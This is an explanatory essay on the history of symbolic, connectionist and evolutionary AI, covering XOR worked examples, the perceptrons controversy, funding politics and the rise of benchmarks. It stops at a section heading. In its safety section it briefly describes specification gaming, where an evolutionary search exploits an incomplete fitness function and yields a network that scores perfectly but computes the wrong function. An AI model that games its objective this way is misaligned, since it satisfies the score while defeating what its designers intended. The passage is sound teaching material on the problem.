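# Symbolic, connectionist and evolutionary AI: how the approaches coexisted, and what convergence on deep learning means for safety

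## Three ways of building artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as solving problems, understanding language or recognising objects in a picture. Researchers have taken three main approaches. In symbolic AI, people write explicit symbols and rules, and a computer applies them. In connectionism, people build networks of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. In evolutionary computation, a program varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best.

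Symbolic, connectionist and evolutionary AI all go back to the early decades of computing, and researchers worked on them side by side for most of the field's history. Since about 2012, most research and investment has moved to deep learning, the current form of connectionism, in which many-layered networks learn from large datasets. People concerned with AI safety disagree about whether this convergence helps. If nearly every advanced system has the same basic design, the systems may share flaws, but a fix for one may also work on the others. Much of the disagreement is about how each kind of system works and how much a person can learn by looking inside it.

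### What the builder supplies and what the machine finds

The classic statement of the symbolic view is Newell and Simon's 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which defined a physical symbol system. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are symbols in some physical relation, such as being next to each other; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Expressions can also designate processes, which the system then carries out. Newell and Simon hypothesised that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that analysis would show anything with general intelligence, including people, to be a physical symbol system,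 and by "sufficient" that people can organise any large enough system of this kind to be intelligent. They presented the hypothesis as a claim about nature that evidence could overturn.

In symbolic AI, the builder supplies the knowledge and the rules, and the machine finds the steps that lead from them to a conclusion. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, the logician Avigad (2025) gives three examples. Researchers wrote grammars to process language. They built expert systems, programs that stand in for human specialists, by encoding the specialists' knowledge as rules. For computer vision, they wrote procedures that picked out corners, edges and faces.

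Connectionist AI centers on learning, whereas symbolic AI centers on reasoning. *Deep Learning for AI*, a lecture by the Turing Award winners Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts how the two approaches represent symbols. In a logic-based system, a symbol has no inner structure, and its meaning lies entirely in its relations to other symbols. A neural network turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers, and similar things get similar vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, they have nearly the same effect on the rest of the network, so what the network has learned about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule about weekdays. The builder supplies an architecture (the number of units and how they are connected), a body of data, and a loss, a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Training finds the connection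 strengths, or weights.

Evolutionary computation starts from a claim about where intelligence can come from and leaves open what it consists of. In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer point to natural evolution as a problem solver that produced *Homo sapiens*. The builder supplies a representation, which is a format for candidate solutions (a string of bits, a list of numbers, or a tree that encodes a program), and a fitness function that scores them. The algorithm then searches for candidates that score well. Eiben and Schoenauer add that the fitness function is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem, and that computing it takes 99% of the total effort in most real applications.

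### One small task, solved three times

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

In symbolic AI, a person solves XOR by writing a rule that outputs 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they don't. The person already knows the answer, and the machine only applies the rule. Anyone who can read the rule can see that it is correct.

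For a connectionist the simplest thing to try is a single threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more. In symbols, y = step(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b). No choice of weights makes this work, and *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, proves it from the four conditions that the unit would have to meet:

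- Input (0,0) must give 0, so b < 0.
- Input (0,1) must give 1, so w2 + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1,0) must give 1, so w1 + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1,1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b < 0.

Adding the two middle lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, or w1 + w2 + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w1 + w2 + b must be positive. This contradicts the last line, in which it is negative. This limit later figured in a controversy over perceptrons, which are networks with a single layer of such units.

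A second layer removes the obstacle. *Breaking Through*, another chapter of the same notes, gives a network with two hidden units, so called because they sit between input and output:

h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
y = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

The unit h1 outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and h2 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit gives 1 only when h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.

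| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | y | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point in terms of h1 and h2, so one threshold can separate it from the other two. But a person who knew the answer chose these weights. In real applications nobody knows the right weights, and the purpose of the approach is to learn them from examples.

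Evolution can also search for the hidden thresholds, t1 and t2, and the output weights, v1 and v2, while the network's shape, its input weights of 1 and its output threshold of 0.5 stay fixed. The hand-built solution has t1 = 0.5, t2 = 1.5, v1 = 1 and v2 = −1. A candidate is any list of four numbers, and its fitness is how many of the four cases it gets right. The numbers below are invented. The program starts with four random candidates, keeps the best one, A, and replaces the other three with copies of A in which it has changed one or two numbers at random.

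| Generation | Candidate | t1 | t2 | v1 | v2 | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1 | C | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | D | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | A1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
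| 2 | A2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | A3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |

A3 solves the task. A real run would usually take longer. This one was lucky because the solution required both a higher t2 and a lower v2 than A had, and neither change helped on its own. Recombination, which builds a new candidate from parts of two parents, can also reach a solution. A child with t2 from A1 and v2 from A2 also scores 4, although A2 is worse than A. This is one reason to give weak candidates some chance of becoming parents, as Eiben and Schoenauer report that most evolutionary algorithms do.

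### Slopes and scores

Connectionists usually find weights by gradient descent. The procedure runs the network on an example, computes the loss L, and calculates for each weight w the derivative ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size, and moves on to the next example. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently. By the chain rule, the derivatives for one layer follow from those of the layer after it, so a single pass from the output back to the input yields the derivative for every weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that hidden units come to represent important features of a task under this training, so nobody has to design h1 and h2 by hand.

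The derivatives have to exist and tell the procedure something, and with the step function they do not. Its output is flat everywhere except at one jump, so a small change in a weight almost always changes nothing and the derivative is zero. Network builders therefore use functions with a slope, such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. Candidate A shows the difference. On input (1,1) the total that reaches its output unit is 0.2, and the step function turns that into a plain wrong answer, 1. A sigmoid in the output unit would give about 0.55, and the derivative of the squared error with respect to v2 would be about 0.27. The number is positive, so descent lowers v2, which is where the solution lies. (The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) pull v2 the other way until t2 has risen, so training has to move several numbers at once.)

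*Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021), a survey, states that evolutionary algorithms assume nothing about the objective except that one can evaluate it. They can therefore work on hard thresholds, if-then rules or the text of a program. However, a fitness score gives them less information than a gradient would. Candidates A and A1 both score 3, although A1 is one change away from a solution and A is two. One backward pass gives a direction for every weight, while one fitness evaluation gives a single number for the whole candidate, and this difference becomes enormous with billions of weights.

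### Methods that fit none of the three groups

The three-way grouping is a convention. Bengio and colleagues count two paradigms. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts genetic algorithms under connectionism because both are inspired by biology. *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2015) adds Bayesians and "analogizers" to the symbolic, connectionist and evolutionary schools. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning as the founding paradigms, and omits evolution. The approaches can also be combined. The example above used evolution to set the weights of a network, and many later systems join approaches on purpose.

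Statistical and Bayesian methods are hard to classify. A Bayesian program starts from a person's explicit model of how causes produce evidence, which resembles symbolic AI, and then uses data to work out how probable each cause is, which resembles learning. In much of classical statistics, a person picks the features and the weights are fitted to the data. Exclusive-or can be solved this way too. If the single threshold unit is given the product x1·x2 as a third input, step(x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 − 0.5) is right in all four cases. The person who chose the product did the work of a network's hidden layer. *Breaking Through* draws the same distinction between chosen and learned features when it compares neural networks with kernel methods, a statistical family in which the practitioner fixes the features in advance.

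### Diversity of methods, of topics and of agendas

A claim that AI research has become less diverse may concern methods, topics or research agendas. Diversity of methods is the range of ways people build systems for the same purpose. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) uses a similar concept, "technological diversity", which is the degree to which different technologies for similar purposes exist side by side. Diversity of topics is the range of subjects papers cover. A research agenda is the set of questions a group chooses to work on and the results it counts as progress.

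A field's methods, topics and agendas can vary independently. If every researcher trained deep networks, some on proteins and others on weather or chess, the field would still cover many topics. Researchers who write rules, train networks or evolve programs could also all compete on one image benchmark (a fixed task and dataset for ranking systems). Two laboratories that share a method and a topic can still differ in agenda. One may count a higher benchmark score as progress, and the other an explanation of how the network arrives at its answers.

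The distinction between methods and research agendas matters when interpreting the evidence. Klinger and colleagues measured the topics of papers in a large database of preprints. They treat topic diversity as closely related to technological diversity because most of the topics are research and technological subjects. That is a fair working assumption, but a count of topics is only indirect evidence about methods. Both methods and agendas matter for safety, because systems built with the same methods may share flaws, and researchers with similar agendas may not look for them.

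### What counts as a safety problem

An AI system poses a safety problem if it does what nobody intended, or if nobody can check what it will do. The exclusive-or example can illustrate the first kind. Suppose the fitness function had tested only three inputs and left out (1,1). Candidate A would have received a perfect score in the first generation, and the search would have stopped with a network that computes ordinary "or". The search would have worked correctly, but the score would have measured something other than what its author wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming. A network trained on the same three examples could go wrong in the same way, as could a rule written carelessly by a person. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and all three approaches need it.

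A system with only four cases is easy to check, but one with a hundred yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 cases, about 1.3 × 10^30. That is too many to test, so we have to learn something from inside the system. Newell and Simon assumed this was possible. They wrote that programs are not black boxes, and that we can open them up and find the flaw by inspecting them after a few runs. By contrast, Avigad describes concepts in deep learning as "distributed opaquely across billions of parameters". He wants AI to give the reasons and justification that people expect of a doctor or a contractor, and he values mathematics partly as a language for telling a system what we want and checking that we got it. Interpretability research pursues these aims by trying to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, and formal verification does so by trying to prove that a system meets a written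 specification.

Whether a system does what people intended and whether they can understand how it works are separate questions. A neural network may give the intended answer on every case that anyone has tried, even though nobody can explain why. A collection of ten thousand readable rules may still do something its programmers never intended when the rules interact.

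## How the three approaches coexisted from the 1940s to the 1990s

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. Their model neuron fires if its inputs reach a threshold, much like the single unit in the exclusive-or example. They showed that networks of these neurons can compute expressions of propositional logic, so the paper can be considered an ancestor of both symbolic AI and connectionism. The model had no learning procedure, but the psychologist Donald Hebb supplied the idea for one in 1949, when he proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger if one repeatedly activates the other.

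Alan Turing suggested learning and evolution as methods for building intelligent machines as early as 1948. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report from that year that stayed unpublished for about two decades, he described networks of simple, randomly wired units in which a trainer could enable or disable individual connections. He also mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared changes in the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he considered giving the child a built-in system of logical inference. All three approaches therefore appear in this one paper. Turing also warned in it that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what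 was going on inside it.

Researchers did not yet have to choose a side. Many of them met under the heading of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes Allen Newell, who later remembered the period as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". Researchers disagreed about whether to use continuous quantities or symbols, whether to study problem solving or recognition, whether to learn from psychology or neurophysiology, and whether performance or learning mattered more. They held many combinations of views. By about 1965, in Newell's account, these four disagreements had merged into one.

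The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their two co-authors conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their list of topics included neural networks. But according to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), McCarthy later wrote that he had invented the term partly to get away from cybernetics.

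When the workshop met in 1956, Newell and Herbert Simon were the only participants with a program that could do something like mathematics, according to Vayre's *Artificial intelligence* (2022). Their Logic Theorist, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw, worked backwards from the target theorem. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield the target in one step, and made whatever was missing into a new subgoal. Trying every proof would have taken far too long, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps were worth trying. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon later made this kind of search their second general hypothesis about intelligence, alongside the physical symbol system hypothesis.

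### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that learned to recognise patterns, and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for it. His Mark I perceptron had a "retina" of 400 photocells, 512 association units that each took signals from up to 40 of those cells, and eight output units. The wiring from the retina to the association units stayed fixed. The machine learned by changing the weights between the association units and the outputs. Electric motors changed these weights by turning potentiometers.

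For one output unit, the learning rule is

w_i ← w_i + (t − y)·a_i

where a_i is 1 if association unit i is active and 0 otherwise, t is the wanted output and y the actual one. If the output unit stays silent when it should fire, the weights of all active association units go up. If it fires wrongly, they go down. Rosenblatt claimed that this procedure would always succeed after a finite number of corrections, provided that some set of weights could do the task at all. Minsky did not believe it at first, but it is a theorem.

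In July 1958 Rosenblatt and ONR showed the press a simulation on an IBM computer that correctly classified 97 out of 100 squares as being on the left or right of the field. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But a perceptron treated two images as similar if they overlapped on its retina, so, as Olazaran points out, it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt knew this, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen open problems, which included separating a figure from its background and training the connections before the last layer.

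### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had built a neural network as a student but had lost faith in the idea. From 1963 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT, worked out what a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do, and they published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. An association unit connected to the whole retina could compute the answer by itself, so they asked what a perceptron can compute if each unit is connected to only a small part. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of retina points from which any one of its association units receives input.

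One of their test cases was parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is on. For this task the order has to equal the number of points on the retina, n. The proof takes a few steps:

- Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Shuffling the points does not change the right answer, so we can average the perceptron's weighted sum over all possible shuffles and it will still be above the threshold in the odd cases only.
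- The averaged sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on. Since no unit sees more than k points, it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
- This polynomial has to be at or below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, at or below it at m = 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses a line n times has a degree of at least n, so k must be at least n.

With two points, parity is exclusive-or and the order must be 2, which is why a single unit could solve it once it had the product x1·x2 as an extra input. To compute parity on the Mark I, one association unit would have needed wires from all 400 photocells, ten times the limit.

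Connectedness, the question of whether all active points belong to one figure, also defeats perceptrons whose association units each see a patch of limited width. Picture three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line either to the upper line (state 0) or to the lower one (state 1). If both ends are in the same state, one line is left over and the figure is in two pieces. If they differ, the figure is connected. The lines are so long that no unit sees both ends. Let L0 and L1 be what the units at the left end contribute in each state, R0 and R1 the same for the right end, and M everything else, including the threshold. The perceptron then has to satisfy four conditions:

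- L0 + M + R0 ≤ 0
- L1 + M + R0 > 0
- L0 + M + R1 > 0
- L1 + M + R1 ≤ 0

The first and last lines add up to zero or less, and the middle two add up to more than zero. But the two sums are equal, so no weights can satisfy all four lines. This is the exclusive-or proof again, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer can check connectedness with very little memory.

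These results are sound, but they do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights, which the book discusses only in a short passage. There Minsky and Papert said that confirming or rejecting "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" was an important research problem, and acknowledged that somebody might find a powerful convergence theorem. Researchers already knew that a network with a hidden layer could compute exclusive-or, but they lacked a good way to train one.

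### How the book became a refutation

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970. He wrote that people cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so it was strange to fault a model of human perception for failing to do so. He also complained that they had treated the simple perceptron as the finished design, when its inventors regarded it as a first step. His reply had little effect, and many people came to believe that the book had shown neural networks in general to be a dead end.

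Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this belief owed more to the rise of symbolic AI than to the proofs. As symbolic AI gained its own funding and authority, he says, the book's reputation as a refutation became part of the field's official history and helped to justify symbolic AI's new position. The dates support him. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had already left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main early collection of AI papers, in 1963. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas by the time the book appeared. The other large network project, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money in 1966, and its members turned to a symbolic robot called Shakey. The book, published in 1969, cannot have caused all this, although Minsky had been making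 similar arguments at conferences for a decade.

In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and argues that the case against networks was not intrinsically more rational than the case for them. This seems too strong. The theorems were correct, and a funder in 1969 had good reason to doubt the perceptron's defenders, who were asking for patience with multi-layer machines they could not yet train. That doubt was a reason to spend less on networks, but the field came close to dropping the question altogether. Minsky himself said in 1981 that the book had stopped work on perceptrons, and that it had been "too good" because it left nothing for students to do. Papert, by contrast, described the standard history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, in an essay written after networks had returned and now online as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*

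### Who had the money and the computers

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to the sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites. Its managers had a reputation for funding people rather than projects. They chose a few leaders (Minsky at MIT, McCarthy at Stanford, Newell and Simon at Carnegie) and let them decide what to work on. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the government grants of this era as huge and lightly supervised.

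Researchers in symbolic AI disagreed about how to approach it. McCarthy thought the basic problem of AI was one of logic. Minsky did not, and in 1962 McCarthy left MIT to start his own laboratory. Vayre traces two styles of symbolic AI, which insiders called "neat" and "scruffy", to this split. Newell and Simon modelled how people solve hard problems, while Roger Schank at Yale was more interested in everyday understanding.

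Researchers outside the chosen centres had fewer resources. A former ONR official told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never received funding on ARPA's scale. He had been active in a peace movement around the time of the Korean War and could not obtain a security clearance, although ONR found ways to work with him. The network group at the Stanford Research Institute had no computer for simulations until 1964. Money was probably not the only obstacle, since Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought that a much larger perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

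The funding also affected which questions people could ask. In 1968 Minsky wrote that he and his colleagues had agreed to "set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until they better understood how to represent and use it. This excluded learning, which was central to connectionism. In 1973 the main AI conference stopped taking papers on pattern recognition. Those who still studied networks did so as neuroscientists or psychologists, fields in which a network could be interesting as a model of the brain even if it had no practical use. They worked more often in Europe and Japan than in the United States. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections form orderly maps, and Teuvo Kohonen worked on associative memory.

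### Evolution and the engineers

Evolutionary computation took little part in this dispute. Hans Bremermann ran computer experiments on optimisation by evolution and recombination in 1962 (Eiben and Smith, 2012), and during the 1960s three groups independently developed the idea for different purposes. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) give a history of all three in *Evolutionary Computation*.

In the United States, Lawrence Fogel developed evolutionary programming to create artificial intelligence. His method evolved finite-state machines, abstract devices that read one symbol at a time and output another depending on their current state. A machine's fitness depended on how well it predicted the next symbol in a sequence. Mutations could change an output, a transition between states or the starting state, or add or delete a state.

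Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, in Berlin, developed evolution strategies to solve engineering problems. In one early experiment, Rechenberg randomly changed the angles of a hinged plate in a wind tunnel and kept the changes that reduced drag. Evolution strategies work directly on lists of real numbers. A mutation adds a random amount to each number, x_i′ = x_i + σ·N_i(0,1), where N_i(0,1) is a fresh draw from a bell curve and σ sets the typical step size. In later versions, σ is part of the candidate and evolves along with the design, so nobody has to guess the step size in advance.

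John Holland, at the University of Michigan, was after a general theory of adaptation, which he published in 1975 as *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. His genetic algorithms use strings of bits and rely mainly on recombination. To explain why they work, Holland looked at schemata, patterns such as 1\*\*0, in which an asterisk can be either bit. If m(H,t) is the number of strings in generation t that match a schema H, the expected number in the next generation is at least

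m(H,t) · (f(H)/f̄) · (1 − p_c·δ/(l − 1) − p_m·o)

Here f(H)/f̄ is the average fitness of the matching strings relative to that of the population, p_c is the probability of recombination, p_m is the probability of mutation per bit, l is the length of the string, δ is the distance between the first and last fixed bits of the schema, and o is the number of fixed bits. Take strings of 21 bits, p_c = 0.6, p_m = 0.001 and a schema with three fixed bits that is 20% fitter than average. If δ is 2, the expected number of matching strings grows by at least 12% per generation. If δ is 15, the lower bound falls to a factor of 0.66, so the formula no longer guarantees growth, because recombination is more likely to break up a longer pattern. Good short patterns should therefore spread. Bäck and colleagues were not fully persuaded. They noted that the theory is about losses over all the candidates ever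 tried, whereas the user usually wants the single best one, and that coding real numbers as bits can make a problem harder.

Researchers later used the method to evolve programs and neural networks. In genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, each candidate is a program represented as a tree, and recombination swaps branches between two parents. Koza used LISP, the language that McCarthy had designed for symbolic AI. Given sample points from the curve x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, his system could evolve the curve's formula. Neuroevolution applies the same kind of search to neural networks. In 1989 David Montana and Lawrence Davis used a genetic algorithm to set the weights of a network that classified sonar data, and reported better results than with backpropagation.

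This work grew up among engineers because the score that an evolutionary algorithm needs can come from a simulation or a physical test. The usual alternative, mathematical programming, required a formal model simple enough to solve, and Bäck and colleagues complain that such a model often left out the original problem. Engineers could also judge a result, such as the tuning of a chemical plant, without a view on whether the mind manipulates symbols. But scoring thousands of candidates takes a lot of computing, and Bäck and colleagues blame the shortage of powerful computers for much of the field's three decades of obscurity. International conferences on the techniques began only in 1985, and the different schools of evolutionary computation stayed apart until the early 1990s. By then optimisation was by far their largest application, and Fogel's original aim had mostly receded.

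### Expert systems, and the return of networks

Feigenbaum told his former teachers Newell and Simon in 1967 that chess and logic were toy problems. His alternative was the expert system. MYCIN used about 600 rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion" to diagnose blood infections. A separate program, the inference engine, selected which rules to apply and when. Companies wanted systems like this in the 1980s. XCON helped customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computers, and PROSPECTOR looked for mineral deposits. In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year, $850 million computing programme with a large role for AI, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes.

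The market collapsed within the decade. Cardon and colleagues blame complicated systems that could do little, and the special LISP workstations that customers had to buy with them just as ordinary personal computers were improving. Another factor was the cost of maintaining large sets of rules. Cheap computers also allowed researchers whom the big centres had shut out to run their own experiments.

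Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought together a group of connectionists at La Jolla, California, in 1979, and in 1986 the group published two volumes titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group chose that name because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. Also in 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their backpropagation paper, which showed that multi-layer networks could learn. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the underlying method for computing derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos had described a version of backpropagation in 1974. Perhaps someone would have put it to use sooner if more people had been working on networks.

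Backpropagation showed that Minsky and Papert's judgement about multi-layer networks was wrong, but it did not supply the convergence theorem they had asked for, because gradient descent can settle on weights that are better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. Connectionists accepted the loss of the guarantee Rosenblatt had for one layer in exchange for networks that could do more. NETtalk, a network with 18,000 connections, learned to turn written text into speech, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes.

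### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the new connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their best-known argument is about systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that a symbolic system explains this because both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same rules apply to the parts wherever they occur. In a network, one unit might stand for the first thought and another for the second, and a builder could just as easily include only one. They concluded that either connectionism fails to explain a basic fact about minds, or its networks are a way of running a symbolic system on different hardware.

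Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without having a unit for each thought. In his scheme a vector stands for each word and another for each role in the sentence. The network multiplies every entry of a word's vector by every entry of its role's vector and adds up the results. Suppose that John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" becomes

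| | | |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2·(0.6, 0.8) + 1·(0.8, −0.6) | = (2, 1) |
| Second row | 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 3·(0.8, −0.6) | = (3, −1) |

If we multiply each row by the lover vector and add, we get 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2 and 3·0.6 − 1·0.8 = 1. This is John's vector, (2, 1), though no single entry in the table stands for John. Doing the same with the beloved vector gives (1, 3), the vector for the girl. Swapping "John" and "girl" produces a different table from the same parts.

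Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this was not enough. They argued that the parts of a symbolic expression are physically present whenever the expression is, so they can cause what happens next, whereas John can only be computed from Smolensky's table. They also said that Smolensky had shown a network could be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds always are. The second objection has some merit, since nothing in the scheme makes a trained network adopt it, but it also applies to symbolic AI. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbols and rules do not guarantee systematicity either, because one can write a symbolic program that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. Later researchers tested networks experimentally. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks trained on simple commands often failed when familiar words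 came in new combinations. In 2023 they reported that a network specially trained for such combinations did about as well as people on their tests.

### Were there really two camps?

Cardon and colleagues used citations to test the account of AI researchers as two camps. They collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", took the 100 most cited authors and linked pairs who were regularly cited in the same publications. An algorithm that looks for tightly linked groups divided the authors into two, with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon in one group and Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun in the other.

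This is good evidence that the quarrel shaped what people read, but weaker evidence about who agreed with whom. The symbolic group includes the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, among the fiercest critics of symbolic AI, because people cite critics together with their targets. Holland is in the connectionist group, although he did not train his bit strings by gradient descent or treat them as models of neurons. The sample also excludes papers on evolution strategies that never used the words "artificial intelligence".

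Their second chart compares citations over time to two larger collections, one of 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and one of 106,278 on connectionist methods. Connectionism leads in the early years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism again after that. The search terms for the two collections include "expert system", "lisp", "perceptron" and "deep learning", but nothing about evolution, so the chart can show which of the two camps was ahead but could not have revealed a third. Vayre similarly worries that the categories in quantitative histories are often too broad, and the divisions within symbolic AI support this. The two-camp story fairly describes who fought over the name and the money, but it leaves out some of the approaches people were trying.

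### Surviving without a common measure

Each approach survived its bad years because people had uses for it that did not depend on the approval of the leading AI laboratories. Neuroscientists and psychologists kept working on neural networks, and engineers kept working on evolutionary search. If one committee had decided in 1970 which methods to support, it might well have ended work on the networks that later became deep learning.

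The drawback was that nobody could say which approach was ahead, because researchers had different goals. Newell and Simon counted the theorems their programs proved and compared the programs with human problem solvers, Holland wanted a theory of adaptation, and Rechenberg wanted to reduce drag. When Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons could not do a particular task, Block replied that people could not do it either, and there was no accepted test to settle whether that mattered. Koch and Peterson describe the result as unproductive tribalism, in a field that judged itself by peer review and theoretical argument while its funders waited for results. In the late 1980s the American government lost patience and began to score systems on benchmarks.

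## How deep learning became dominant, and how the narrowing of research is measured

DARPA, the Pentagon agency formerly called ARPA, first tried benchmarks in speech recognition, a field with a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never encountered. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Koch and Peterson trace deep learning's later dominance to this idea.

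Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, held the first round in 1987 with two entries. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a type of model that linguists had earlier dismissed as "dumb engineering". It treats speech as a signal produced by a sequence of hidden states, such as speech sounds. The model estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given signal, then looks for the most probable sequence of states. BBN won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams, the hidden Markov model beat the rules by a wide margin.

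Counting correct words is a crude way to judge speech recognition, since missing "not" lowers the score no more than missing "the". But the score settled an argument that years of debate had not, and it let people compare programs without agreeing on what intelligence is. Benchmarks soon spread to computer vision and information retrieval. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became one of the best-known datasets in the field. Conferences began to run their own contests, and a record score gradually became almost necessary for publishing at the main machine learning conferences. Symbolic AI therefore started losing ground to statistics about 25 years before deep learning took over.

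### Two decades without a clear winner

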